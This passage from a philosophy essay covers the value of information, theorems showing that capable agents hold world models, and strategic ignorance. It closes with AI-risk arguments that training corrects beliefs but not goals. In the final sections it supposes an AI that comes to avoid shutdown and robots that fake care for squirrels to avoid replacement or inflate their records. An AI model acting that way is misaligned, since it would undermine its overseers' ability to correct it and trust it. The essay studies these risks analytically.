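The left side is the expected utility of looking first and then choosing the best act given the result. The right side is the expected utility of choosing one act without looking. With the 80% test, drilling contributes 0.4 × 100 − 0.1 × 60 = 34 through the positive results and 0.1 × 100 − 0.4 × 60 = −14 through the negative ones. Drilling without the test therefore has an expected utility of 20, while drilling only after a positive result has an expected utility of 34.

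The proof is short:

1. Take the act that is best without looking. The right side is the sum of what this act contributes over all the possible results.
2. For each result, the best act given that result contributes at least as much as this one, because this one was also available.
3. Adding up over all the results, the left side must be at least as great as the right.

The two sides are equal only if one act would be best whatever the result, as with the 60% test. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare the informed agent to a government that can give each American state the tax system that suits it best. The country's total income will be at least as high as under any single system, since the government could still give every state the same one.

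The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The observation is free, in time and missed opportunities as well as money.
- The agent maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes's rule, so that her new probability for *h* after learning *e* is the old probability of *h* and *e* together, divided by the old probability of *e*. She also expects to do this.
- Making the observation doesn't affect whether her acts will succeed, and she doesn't mind having the knowledge.
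- Nobody else reacts to what she has learned.

Schwarz argues in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the theorem's conclusion does not always hold, because it depends on presuppositions, and when these fail, an agent can be better off not knowing.

Even when the assumptions hold, looking is better only in expectation, according to the agent's own probabilities. Suppose the company thinks the test is 80% accurate, but its results are in fact random. The company expects to make 34. But it will drill half the time, regardless of where the ore is, and make only 10 on average, less than it would make without the test. An agent therefore needs a roughly accurate view of how reliable its sources are before it can count on gaining from them.

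Others found the result before Good. Frank Ramsey proved something similar in a note that stayed unpublished until long after his death, Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, and L. J. Savage proved a version in 1954. Good added that the theorem also covers evidence we already have, if we think of it as a record we can consult without expense or effort. The theorem gives instrumentalists a more general argument than the appeal to good habits, but it doesn't meet Kelly's objection. If none of his decisions will ever depend on which hand Bertrand Russell used, evidence about it is worth nothing to him, and the theorem gives him no reason to consult it.

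### The same evidence for opposite goals

Suppose that a second company wants to bury waste and needs a dry hole. For this company, drilling pays 100 if there is no ore and loses 60 if there is. The tests are worth exactly as much to it as to the first company:

| Expected profit | No test | 80% accurate test | Perfect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that wants ore | 20 | 34 | 50 |
| Company that wants a dry hole | 20 | 34 | 50 |

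One company drills after a positive test result and the other after a negative one, but they can use the same geologist and the same report. Their models of what is underground can be identical, although they want opposite things.

The values match only because the odds are even. If the chance of ore were 0.7, a perfect test would be worth 18 to the first company and 30 to the second, which would not drill without it. The value of evidence therefore depends on the goal. But both companies gain from the test, and neither would do better with a world model that put the ore in the wrong place.

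In his instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom claims more broadly that some instrumental goals are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. One is cognitive enhancement, which means improving an agent's rationality and intelligence. He expects agents to value many kinds of information for the same reason. An agent that wants to count the grains of sand on Boracay and one that wants to make paperclips would both do better if they understood more about the world.

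Cleverness, though, can only help an agent make better use of the evidence it has. However hard the mining company thinks, it can't expect to make more than 20 until it learns something new. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves a general version of this. A world model's predictions are a function of its inputs, so no amount of computation can lead to better decisions than the best ones those inputs support. An agent with a poor model may be far below that limit and have much to gain from thinking, but once it reaches the limit, only new evidence will help.

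Bostrom adds several qualifications, mostly because acquiring information takes resources. An agent with reliable expert advisers may have little use for knowledge of its own. Some irrationality also does little harm. If an agent's probabilities don't obey the rules of probability theory, a clever bookie can offer it bets that each look favourable but together guarantee a loss. But an agent that never expects to meet such a bookie loses little by leaving its probabilities as they are, and it saves the effort of correcting them. Bostrom also gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then, having less need for its brain, digests part of it.

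The value of greater accuracy also depends on what is at stake. If we multiply the mining company's payoffs by a thousand, it should be willing to pay up to 30,000 for the perfect test instead of 30. Bostrom thinks cognitive enhancement would be most valuable to an agent that has more or less unlimited goals and could become the first superintelligence, because it might then be able to shape the whole future to its liking.

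### What an agent must have learned in order to succeed

These arguments show that agents have a reason to want an accurate world model. But an agent can have a reason to do something and still not do it, like the child who had a reason to castle but had never heard of castling. A second group of results shows what agents must have learned if they already succeed. These results apply whether an agent wanted an accurate model or acquired one in training without wanting it.

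Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved that any agent that can keep making good decisions across a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The agent could also use this model to work out how to pursue any other objective there.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an environment that stays the same while the agent's goals vary. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can get from any state to any other. At each step the agent sees the current state and chooses an action, and each possible next state then has a fixed probability given that state and action. A complete world model is a list of these probabilities for every state and action.

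The goals are sequences of steps, such as cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charger. A goal can allow alternatives, such as cleaning the two rooms in either order. Its depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent is competent up to depth *n*, with failure rate δ, if its chance of success on every goal of depth at most *n* is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. For example, if the best possible chance is 0.8 and δ is 0.1, the agent's chance of success must be at least 0.72.

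Richens and colleagues show that we can recover the environment's probabilities from such an agent just by giving it goals and watching what it does first. Suppose we want to know how often pulling a stiff lever opens a gate:

1. We give a robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can press a green button and then pull the lever 100 times, with the gate opening *at most* r times. Or it can press a red button and then pull the lever 100 times, with the gate opening *more than* r times.
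2. Once it has pressed a button, the robot can only keep pulling the lever and see what happens. To have the best chance of success, it must press the button for the likelier outcome.
3. We start with r at 0 and repeat the request with higher and higher values. If the gate opens 30% of the time, an ideal robot will press red at first and switch to green when r reaches 30.
4. Dividing 30 by 100 gives us the probability, although we never watched the gate.

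A robot that is merely competent may switch a little early or late, since it costs little to back the less likely outcome when the two are nearly equal. But it can't be far out, because it would then fail too often at goals it is supposed to be able to achieve. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, restates the resulting bound. If *p* is the true probability, the error in the recovered estimate is at most:

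> √( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose the true probability is one half and an agent succeeds only half as often as it could. The estimate is within 0.1 of the truth if the agent is competent at goals of up to 101 steps, and within 0.01 if it is competent at goals of up to 10,001 steps. The more steps an agent can plan for, and the less often it fails, the more accurate its model must be.

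No real agent is this reliable at every goal, so Richens and colleagues also tested less reliable agents, trained on random experience of an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee was useless for them. The world models recovered from these agents were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

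The result does not extend to agents that only pursue immediate goals. Such an agent can choose perfectly without its behaviour revealing anything about the probabilities. For instance, to pick the better of two levers, it only needs to know which one works more often, not how often either works.

### Hidden states and single goals

Later work has relaxed the assumptions. Cifuentes extends the result to agents that act partly at random, provided they succeed more than half as often as they could. An agent that chose between the two buttons by tossing a coin would always do at least half as well as possible, and we would learn nothing from watching it. He also shows that goals with just two alternatives are enough, and that the error then shrinks faster as the goals get longer. In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) requires the agent to do well only on average over a range of tasks.

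Both also cover environments that the agent can't fully see. Cifuentes points out that, strangely, this result applies even if every state looks the same to the agent. The goals concern the true states, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If we define the goals by what the agent observes, the agent no longer needs to know the world behind its observations. The theorem might also fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly. Nayebi instead uses tasks about future observations, and shows that an agent must then keep track of the differences in its past that affect what it should predict.

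All these theorems concern information that we can recover from an agent's behaviour. Richens and colleagues say the theorems don't show that the agent uses a world model to plan, or what it knows in any deeper sense. If beliefs are "maps by which we steer", as Armstrong said, then to show that an agent has beliefs we would also have to prove that it steers by the map we recovered.

Another limitation is that these agents can take on many different goals, while Bostrom's sand-counter has only one final goal. Its instrumental goals may still be extremely varied, since counting the sand could involve mining, shipbuilding and keeping people off the beach. But how varied they are depends on the final goal and what achieving it requires.

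Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, study what an ideal agent with a single goal reveals about its environment. They prove that if we know nothing about an environment with *n* states and *m* actions, learning which action the agent would take in each state gives us exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment. The amount is the same for any goal of collecting rewards for being in certain states, as long as the rewards are not all equal. This is because of a symmetry like the even odds in the ore example. If we know nothing about what the actions do, every pattern of behaviour is equally likely to be the best one, whatever the goal.

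The amount is also small. For 20 states and five actions, it is about 46 bits, just enough to specify the best action in each state. A complete model would have to specify 1,900 separate probabilities. Two agents with different goals must have the same *amount* of information, but they need not have the same information. An agent with one fixed goal in a familiar environment may therefore need to know very little, and what it knows might not help an agent with a different goal.

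### Where a model can be wrong without loss

A world model can also be badly wrong and still lead to perfect decisions. Suppose the mining company might find copper or tin, which sell for the same price. The true chances are 0.4 for copper, 0.1 for tin and 0.5 for neither. The company's model swaps the chances of copper and tin, but it still correctly predicts that drilling is worth 20.

*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) made this idea precise. Agents that plan with a model often evaluate a way of behaving by adding the expected reward from the next step to the expected value of the resulting state. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of ways of behaving and a given set of ways of valuing states, if this calculation always has the same result with either model. The company's model and the true one are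 equivalent in this sense, so the company may as well use the false model if it is simpler.

The model's mistake matters once someone with different interests uses it. Suppose a third company can sell copper but not tin, so it makes 100 if it finds copper and loses 60 otherwise. Drilling is really worth 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 60 = 4 to this company. But if it used the faulty model, it would calculate 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 60 = −44 and wrongly decide not to drill.

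Grimm and colleagues prove that, in general, as we add more ways of behaving and more ways of valuing states, fewer models remain equivalent to the true one, until only the true one is left. With 20 states and five actions, five ways of behaving and 20 ways of valuing states are enough to rule out every other model, provided they are sufficiently different from each other. An agent that has to serve many purposes therefore has much less room for error in its model than an agent that serves one.

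They also show that trying to be accurate about everything can be a mistake. A learner with limited capacity that chooses the model most likely to have produced its data may make worse decisions, even when it could have learned a model that led to the same decisions as a fully accurate one. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) develops the principle further and observes that the classical methods may spend effort modelling things irrelevant to the task.

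More recent work on AI agents takes the same approach. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes models that represent different parts of the world at different levels of abstraction, depending on what is useful. In *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026) used a language model to predict what would happen when a robot arm moved blocks around a table. They restricted the predictions to actions that were likely to work, such as picking up a block with nothing on top of it. This gave the robot fewer options to search through, and it earned higher rewards than with a model of everything. They also proved that an agent that can reliably carry out a range of such actions must have a *partial* world model.

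Even the most general theorems don't show that an agent needs a complete world model. Nayebi shows that an agent can perfectly predict the result of each action without knowing what would have happened if it had acted differently on a particular occasion. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can achieve every goal in a fixed environment without knowing which of two things that change together causes the other. For example, a robot that controls only the heating can plan well if it knows that the thermometer reading and the room temperature rise together. It needs to know which causes which only if someone might heat the thermometer directly. Adapting to new environments therefore takes more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

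Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test. For example, an extremely capable agent could be wrong about the names of all the ancient Assyrian kings if nothing it does will ever depend on them.

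## When ignorance or error pays

Good's theorem may not hold if other people react to what an agent has learned, or if she minds knowing it. Even free and perfectly reliable information can then leave her worse off. Avoiding information for this reason is called strategic ignorance. Some authors go further and argue that people sometimes gain from false beliefs.

All of these cases could be exceptions to the claim that an accurate world model helps with nearly any goal. But if the agent would no longer gain from ignorance or error once she could keep her knowledge private, commit herself in advance, or change how she acts without changing what she believes, then the gain depends on a limitation that a more capable agent might not have.

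### When other people react

A threat works only if it reaches the person it is meant for. As the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), a racketeer can't sell protection to a customer he can't find, and a kidnapper can't expect a ransom if he can't contact the victim's family. Schelling suggested a law to confine the victim's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurs, though he admitted this might be impractical.

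Suppose a racketeer can commit himself to burning down a shop unless the shopkeeper pays him 10. Losing the shop would cost the shopkeeper 50. Burning it would cost the racketeer 5, because he might go to prison. Before the racketeer decides, the shopkeeper either stays at home or goes somewhere that no message can reach, and the racketeer sees which he does. The table gives the shopkeeper's payoff first and the racketeer's second:

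| | Racketeer commits himself to the threat | Racketeer makes no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper can receive messages | −10, +10 | 0, 0 |
| Shopkeeper can't receive messages | −50, −5 | 0, 0 |

If the shopkeeper stays at home, he will pay when threatened, because losing 10 is better than losing 50. The racketeer can foresee this, so he makes the threat. If the shopkeeper has gone away, a threat would cost the racketeer 5 and gain him nothing, so he doesn't make it. The shopkeeper therefore loses 10 if he can learn about threats, and nothing if he can't.

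But the shopkeeper has to leave before the racketeer commits himself, or he loses his shop. Schelling says it does no good to be out of town when the messenger arrives with a threat that the other side can no longer withdraw.

The shopkeeper's safety also depends on what the racketeer believes. If the racketeer isn't sure a message will get through, the threat is worth making only if he thinks the chance is more than one third. So a shopkeeper who seemed out of reach but secretly had his letters forwarded would be as safe as one who really was out of reach, and he would lose only 10 instead of 50 if the racketeer threatened him anyway. Schelling thought that genuine ignorance might still be the best defence because it is more convincing than a pretence, but this is an advantage only for people who can't pretend well enough.

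The shopkeeper could also stay at home and read all his letters if he could make himself unable to pay. Schelling mentions bank vaults with time locks, and trucks with signs saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm or locks, which makes it pointless to threaten him however much he knows.

Derek Parfit used Schelling's ideas in a more extreme example. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot the man's children one by one unless he opens the safe where he keeps his gold. The police are fifteen minutes away. If the man hands over the gold, the robber will probably kill the whole family so that they can't identify his car. If the man refuses, the robber will probably kill a child to show that he means it. So the man swallows a drug that makes him very irrational for a short time. He says that he loves his children and asks the robber to kill them. When the robber tortures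 him, he says that it is agony and asks for more. Threats can no longer make him open the safe, so the robber can only flee.

Parfit called this "rational irrationality" because the man was rational to take the drug, although what he does under its influence is irrational. Some philosophers reply that an act can't be irrational if it comes from a disposition the person was rational to acquire. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality*, answers that a disposition can be useful at first and later become obviously self-destructive. A person who has made himself ignore all threats usually won't receive any. But if somebody makes a serious threat anyway, ignoring it may be disastrous.

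The drug doesn't have to give the man any false beliefs. He may know that his children are in danger, but they are protected because this knowledge no longer affects what he does. A good enough actor could have had the same protection without the drug, and kept the judgement to get his children out of the house if he had the chance. The drug helps people who can't hide their thoughts or stick to a refusal.

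### When a later self reacts

People also use ignorance to protect themselves from their own later choices. Suppose Clara is going to a party tomorrow where she will be able to smoke. Smoking would give her pleasure worth 10 but later harm her health. The harm is equally likely to be 14 or 30, and she can find out today which it is.

Today, Clara gives the pleasure and the harm their full weight, since both are in the future. But tomorrow the pleasure will be immediate, and she will count the later harm at only half its size. Economists call preferences that shift in this way "time-inconsistent". Her choice tomorrow depends on what she learns today:

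1. If she learns nothing, she expects a harm of 22. Tomorrow she will count this as 11, which is more than 10, so she won't smoke.
2. If she learns that the harm is 30, she will count it as 15 and won't smoke.
3. If she learns that the harm is 14, she will count it as 7 and will smoke. By the standards she has today, this is a loss of 4.

Finding out therefore costs her 2 on average, although the information is free and she will understand it perfectly.

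Carrillo and Mariotti (2000), in *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device*, analyse a more general version, in which a person can keep gathering free evidence about how harmful something is. They show that if she can't commit to what she will consume and learn in future, she may stop before she has learned everything, and that when she does, she is better off than if she had learned it all.

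Clara wouldn't need to stay ignorant if she could bind herself, for example by skipping the party. If there were also some chance that the harm was only 2, being able to bind herself would be better than ignorance, because she could learn the truth and smoke only when it was worth it. Her ignorance also involves no error. She is right that the harm is equally likely to be 14 or 30, so her world model is accurate but less detailed than it could be.

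Ignorance can also help a person give in to temptation. *Strategic self-ignorance* describes an experiment with restaurant-style meals, in which diners could taste the food but couldn't tell how many calories it contained. 58% of them ignored free calorie information, and those whose health was at risk ate significantly more as a result. Its explanation is that people feel less guilty about overindulging if they don't know how bad it is for them. Clara avoids information to protect her future health, whereas these diners avoided it at the expense of theirs.

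### When conscience or reputation reacts

Guilt can also lead people to avoid learning how their choices affect others. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) tested this with a "dictator game", in which one participant decides how much money she and another participant receive. Option A gave the dictator $6 and the other person $1, while option B gave each $5. When dictators knew both payoffs, 74% chose B.

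Other dictators knew that A would give them $6 and B would give them $5, but not how much the other person would get. The other person's payments were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, A was better for both people. The dictators could find out for free by clicking a button. Grossman and Hua (2025) report in *Willful ignorance in social decisions* that 44% chose without finding out. When A was in fact bad for the other person, only 37% of these dictators chose B.

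Perhaps some of them just didn't want to make another click or wait any longer. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, therefore had dictators open one of two folders, one of which revealed the other person's payments. Staying ignorant took as much effort as finding out. The experimenters also couldn't tell who had chosen what. The results were similar:

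| | Chose B when they knew the payments | Chose B when they could stay ignorant | Stayed ignorant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, Weber and Kuang | 74% | 37% | 44% |
| Larson and Capra | 78% | 22% | 53% |

Larson and Capra had only 54 participants, half of them dictators, but there is now much more evidence. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined experiments with 6,531 participants and 33,603 decisions, and found that 40% of participants avoided easily available information about how their choices affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when participants received the information. But the results vary widely. Across 14 of the published studies, Grossman and Hua found that between 16% and 73% of participants stayed ignorant, and they mention experiments in Norway and with charitable donations that found no effect.

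It is much less clear why people avoid the information. The usual explanation is that they want to take the extra money without thinking of themselves as selfish. Exley and Kessler (2023), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested this by giving the dictator's payment to a third person. These dictators couldn't act selfishly, so they had nothing to gain from ignorance. But most still didn't look. In the first of six studies, the share who avoided the information fell only from 67% to about 55%. Across all six, Exley and Kessler attribute between 14% and 34% of the avoidance to people's concern for their image.

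Some of the remaining avoidance seems to come from laziness, inattention or confusion. When Exley and Kessler required participants to first choose whether to see the information, the share who avoided it fell from 65% to 21%. In another version, where the participant received both payments, looking first raised expected earnings from 90 cents to $1.05, yet 55% didn't look.

For people who do avoid information strategically, it matters whose opinion they worry about. A dictator who cares only what others think would do best to look in secret and then take the money if she still wants it. Larson and Capra found that most dictators who looked, and learned that A was bad for the other person, chose A anyway. They suggest that these dictators may have felt less guilty because the other person couldn't know they had looked. The numbers are too small to rely on, but this is what we would expect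 if privacy can serve the same purpose as ignorance.

If she is worried about her opinion of herself, she can't keep the knowledge private in the same way. It is surprising that ignorance still helps, since she knows she chose not to look. Courts accept this excuse less readily, and the judge in the Enron fraud case told jurors to be sceptical of it. An agent that didn't feel guilt, or that always did what it thought was right, would have no use for this kind of excuse.

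### When one mistake costs more than another

Suppose a deer hears a rustle in the bushes. If it stays and there is a predator, it loses 100. If it runs and there is nothing there, it wastes energy worth 1. If *p* is the probability of a predator, running is better whenever:

> 100*p* > 1 − *p*, that is, *p* > 1/101

The deer should therefore run even if the chance of a predator is only slightly above 1%. If the chance is 2%, staying has an expected loss of 2 and running has an expected loss of 0.98, so the deer should run even though there will be no predator 49 times out of 50.

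The psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss called this idea error management theory. When one kind of mistake is much more harmful than the other, natural selection should favour animals that often make the less harmful one. The calculation shows that the deer should *act* cautiously, but not that it should hold false beliefs. It can run while being 98% sure that nothing is there, just as people insure their houses against fire without expecting them to burn down.

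A false belief could produce the same behaviour. If a deer ran only when it thought a predator was more likely than not, it would have to exaggerate a 2% chance to more than 50% in order to run. But this would cause problems as soon as the harm from running changed. Suppose the deer is starving, so that leaving its food does 50 units of harm instead of 1. It should now run only if the chance of a predator is more than one third. A deer that knows the chance is 2% will stay and eat, while one that has exaggerated the chance will run and may starve. The exaggeration might also keep it away from good grazing for no reason. Exaggerating helps only if the deer's brain can't adjust how much evidence it needs before it runs.

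The psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett rely on this distinction in their review, *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009). They first separate false beliefs that result from a breakdown of the system that forms beliefs from those that arise when it is working normally. They then ask whether any of the second kind exist because the false beliefs themselves were useful to our ancestors. They exclude cases that we can explain as cautious behaviour without any commitment to what is true, as well as false beliefs that are only a by-product of a useful system. Of the candidates they examine, only positive illusions remain, which are flattering beliefs such as an inflated view of one's own abilities or prospects.

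According to McKay and Dennett's reply, *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief* (2009), some commentators saw no convincing evidence that any false beliefs are adaptive, while others thought the evidence was obvious and widespread.

Even if positive illusions are adaptive, whether people need them depends on how they help. They may keep people working on things that are worth finishing. Suppose a project costs 10 and has a one in five chance of earning 100, so its expected profit is 10. Someone who would be too discouraged to carry on at those odds will do better if she overestimates them. But someone who can carry on because she sees that the project is worth it doesn't need the illusion, and she will know to stop if the odds fall to one in twenty. Illusions may instead help more directly, for example if optimism reduces stress and so improves a person's health. That benefit comes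 from the belief itself, so she can't get it just by acting differently.

### Overconfidence in a contest

*The evolution of overconfidence* (Dominic Johnson and James Fowler, 2011) models one positive illusion mathematically. Two animals want the same resource, and each can claim it or leave it. If only one claims it, that animal gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one gets the resource. Neither can judge the other's strength accurately, and each claims the resource if it believes it is the stronger.

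Johnson and Fowler showed that selection favours animals that overestimate their own strength, but only when the resource is valuable enough compared with the harm from fighting. Overconfident animals get resources that stronger but more cautious rivals fail to claim, and they don't walk away from fights they would have won.

The result depends heavily on the rule that the animals follow. Suppose that the resource is worth 10, each animal loses 2 in a fight, and an animal has a 30% chance of being the stronger one. Even if its rival is certain to fight, making a claim is worth 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 on average. But under this rule, an animal claims the resource only if it thinks it is the stronger one, so an animal with accurate beliefs misses the gain that an overconfident animal gets.

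An accurate animal could gain just as much by asking whether a claim was worth making instead of whether it was stronger than its rival. Against a rival that is certain to fight, it would make a claim whenever its chance of being stronger was above 20%. If its chance was 10%, it would leave, whereas an animal confident enough to fight would lose 1 on average. In this model, overconfidence is useful because it makes up for a poor rule. The model may explain why animals with such a rule are overconfident, but it doesn't show that error would help an agent that could weigh what it stood to gain and lose.

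Overconfidence might also help by frightening rivals away. Robert Trivers suggested that people deceive themselves to deceive others more convincingly. But, as with the shopkeeper, self-deception helps only an agent that can't hide what it knows.

### Beliefs that are pleasant or cheap to get wrong

*Optimal Expectations* (2005), by Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker, starts from the fact that people enjoy looking forward to good things. An optimistic belief therefore makes a person happier now, but it also leads her to make worse decisions. In the paper's model, people have the beliefs that best balance these two effects.

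For example, suppose that a woman overestimates her chance of inheriting a house by *x* percentage points. She gets 2*x* of extra pleasure from looking forward to it, and loses *x*² because she saves too little:

| Overestimate (percentage points) | Pleasure | Cost of worse decisions | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | −3 |

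She does best if she overestimates her chance by one point. Saving slightly less than the best amount does almost no harm, while even a small overestimate adds to her pleasure. Brunnermeier and Parker find more generally that, for people who enjoy anticipation, a little optimism typically brings a real gain and does almost no harm. The best amount of optimism shrinks when more depends on the decision. If the same error did ten times as much harm in this example, she should overestimate her chance by only a tenth of a point.

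She would still have reason to be optimistic if she kept her knowledge private or bound herself to save more. If she could save the right amount whatever she believed, the error would do her less harm, so she could benefit from being more optimistic. She might do without the false belief if she could get the same pleasure from a daydream, but expecting a house is probably more enjoyable than imagining one.

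A more capable agent could therefore still gain from a false belief of this kind, but only if it cared about its own state of mind. An agent whose only final goal was to make paperclips would get nothing from a pleasant expectation, and would make fewer paperclips if the expectation led it to plan badly. The exception depends on the agent's final goals, so it doesn't show that error is useful for goals in general.

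The economist Bryan Caplan applied a similar idea to politics and also used the term "rational irrationality". Suppose a voter enjoys believing that a tariff will make her country richer, when it would cost her $1,000. If her chance of deciding the election is one in ten million, the expected cost of voting on this belief is a hundredth of a cent, so she can enjoy the belief almost for free.

Parfit's man made himself irrational to protect his family, whereas Caplan's voter stays irrational because she likes her belief and has almost no incentive to correct it. Caplan distinguishes this irrationality from the older idea that voters are "rationally ignorant" because political information isn't worth the effort of acquiring. People who merely lacked information should be unsure of themselves, and their mistakes should tend to cancel out. But Caplan thinks voters are often confident, and that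 many make the same mistakes. If enough voters like the tariff, they will get it, and each will lose $1,000.

Caplan's account predicts that the voter will think more carefully when mistakes become expensive for her, for example if she runs a business and has to decide whether to buy foreign steel before the tariff comes in. If she didn't enjoy her belief about the tariff, she would gain nothing from keeping it, but almost nothing from correcting it either. Her goals don't motivate her to find out the truth about tariffs any more than the truth about the kings of Assyria.

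### Choosing one's own false belief

We can't calculate the best amount of optimism without knowing the truth. The woman who hopes to inherit a house does best if she overestimates her chance by one point, so either she or something else must keep track of her real chance. But if she knows the chance is 20%, it is hard to see how she can also believe it is 21%.

Strategic ignorance is easier to choose than a false belief because it doesn't require people to believe something they know to be false. The shopkeeper knows that racketeers sometimes threaten people, so he can leave town without knowing about any particular threat. Clara can decide not to find out how harmful smoking is because she knows what she would do in response to each possible answer.

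Parfit describes a man who learns that he is fatally ill and pays a hypnotist to make him believe he is healthy. The hypnotist must also make him forget paying for this, because if he remembered, he would know the belief was false. If the patient still needs to take painkillers or make a will, someone who knows about the illness, such as the hypnotist, will have to see to it.

Evolution can produce useful errors without a hypnotist. If optimistic people had more surviving children, their descendants may be optimistic without anyone having chosen it. Training could have a similar effect on an AI system if it rewarded certain errors. But a tendency acquired this way suits the conditions in which it developed. If those conditions change, the agent may keep making the same error after it has become harmful, unless something in the agent can detect the change.

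Perhaps part of the mind keeps an accurate record and allows pleasant errors only where they are harmless. If Caplan's voter becomes careful as soon as her own money is at stake, she must be able to tell roughly when a mistake would harm her. She need not have known the truth about tariffs all along, since she might work it out only when she needs it. But the more reliably an agent avoids harmful errors while keeping pleasant ones, the more it must be relying on accurate information somewhere. If beliefs are what guide our actions, we may have to count the accurate record among the agent's beliefs, since the agent uses it whenever the outcome matters.

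## The argument that reality corrects beliefs but not goals

Nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to have an accurate model of the world, and the exceptions mostly depend on weaknesses that a more capable agent might not have. People who worry about advanced AI often add that there is no comparable pressure on final goals.

The argument is about how developers train neural networks. They score a network's output, then slightly adjust the numbers inside the network so that it would have scored better. They repeat this an enormous number of times. The formula for the score is called the loss function, and the usual method of adjustment is gradient descent.

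Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a short version of the argument in point 21 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions," he writes. For example, a network that expects ice to sink will make bad predictions about lakes, drinks and ships, and gradient descent will change it. If the network has many false beliefs because it learns badly from evidence, gradient descent will tend to fix that too. But a utility function, a measure of how much an agent wants each possible outcome, has "unbounded degrees of freedom". An agent could have any of a great many utility functions and still keep it after careful reflection. And if a system's goal fits the loss function in every case the developers test, nothing corrects the goal for being wrong in other cases.

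Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, argued in 2022 that good capabilities form "something like an attractor well", meaning that many kinds of training teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully. But the well has a "free parameter", which is what the system is trying to achieve. Similarly, a better map helps a satnav reach any address, but doesn't determine which address it should go to.

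Soares imagines a company that trains a system not to convince itself that bad situations are unlikely, and also trains it to let its operators shut it down. Both seem to work. The system then becomes very good at things far outside its training, which Soares calls a "sharp left turn". He predicts that the training against wishful thinking will last but that the system will start trying to avoid being shut down, because wishful thinking and being shut down both get in the way of almost any goal.

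### Three claims and an argument

It is easy to run together three different claims:

- **Possibility:** almost any final goal could go with almost any level of intelligence. This is the orthogonality thesis.
- **Pressure:** training pushes harder towards accurate beliefs than towards the goals that developers intend.
- **Carry-over:** accurate beliefs carry over to new situations better than intended goals do.

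Possibility doesn't imply Pressure. A tailor could make a suit in almost any size, but most customers get one that fits. Pressure doesn't imply Carry-over either. A boy may learn Latin under pressure and football under none, yet still play football long after he has forgotten Latin.

We can set out the argument for Pressure and Carry-over as follows:

1. There is more or less one right answer to the question of what the world is like, whatever an agent wants.
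2. A system with false beliefs tends to predict or act badly in training, so it scores worse and training corrects it.
3. Systems with different final goals can behave identically in training, and then they get the same score.
4. Skills support one another, but they don't bring any particular final goal with them. Having part of the intended goal doesn't pull a system towards the rest of it.
5. So training pushes harder towards accurate beliefs than towards the intended goal.
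6. In a new situation, an agent has a reason to correct its false beliefs whatever it wants, but no comparable reason to replace its final goal with the intended one.
7. So accurate beliefs carry over to new situations better than intended goals do.

Suppose some developers want a robot that protects red squirrels, and they train it on an island that has no other kind. The robot's score is the number of squirrels alive at the end of the year. If it believes that squirrels eat seaweed, they will starve, its score will fall, and training will correct the belief. But several robots with different final goals could all get full marks:

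- The first wants red squirrels to thrive.
- The second wants squirrels of any colour to thrive.
- The third wants the developers' records to show a high number of squirrels.
- The fourth wants to count grains of sand, and looks after squirrels only because it expects the developers to replace it if it doesn't.

Premise 4 explains why more training on the island might not help. A robot that learns to forecast storms will probably get better at forecasting floods, but the sand-counter won't come to care more about squirrels. The robot that cares about squirrels of any colour has part of the goal the developers intended, but this gives it no reason to care especially about red ones. By contrast, a robot with a half-right theory of what squirrels eat will keep making wrong predictions.

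But training doesn't correct every false belief. All four robots might believe that every squirrel is red, and this wouldn't affect their scores on the island. The evidence from training fits many theories of the world, just as it fits many goals. So we can't explain the asymmetry just by pointing out that many goals fit the training.

Premise 6 offers a better explanation. If the developers move the robots to the mainland and the robots see a grey squirrel, all four will give up the belief that every squirrel is red. Each has a reason to do so, because a mistaken world model could keep the robot from getting what it wants. But seeing a grey squirrel doesn't show the second robot that it should have cared only about red ones. In Britain, grey squirrels drive out red ones, so a robot that protects both may end up with no red squirrels. Even if it learns what its developers intended, it will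 change its behaviour only if doing so serves something it already wants.

Yudkowsky has another reason for accepting Carry-over. He thinks a fairly simple structure explains why good reasoning works in so many different settings, and that wanting what people want has no equally simple core. A system that has learned to reason well on the island can therefore keep reasoning well elsewhere, but its goals may depend on details that were never tested on the island.

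### Training corrects whatever it scores

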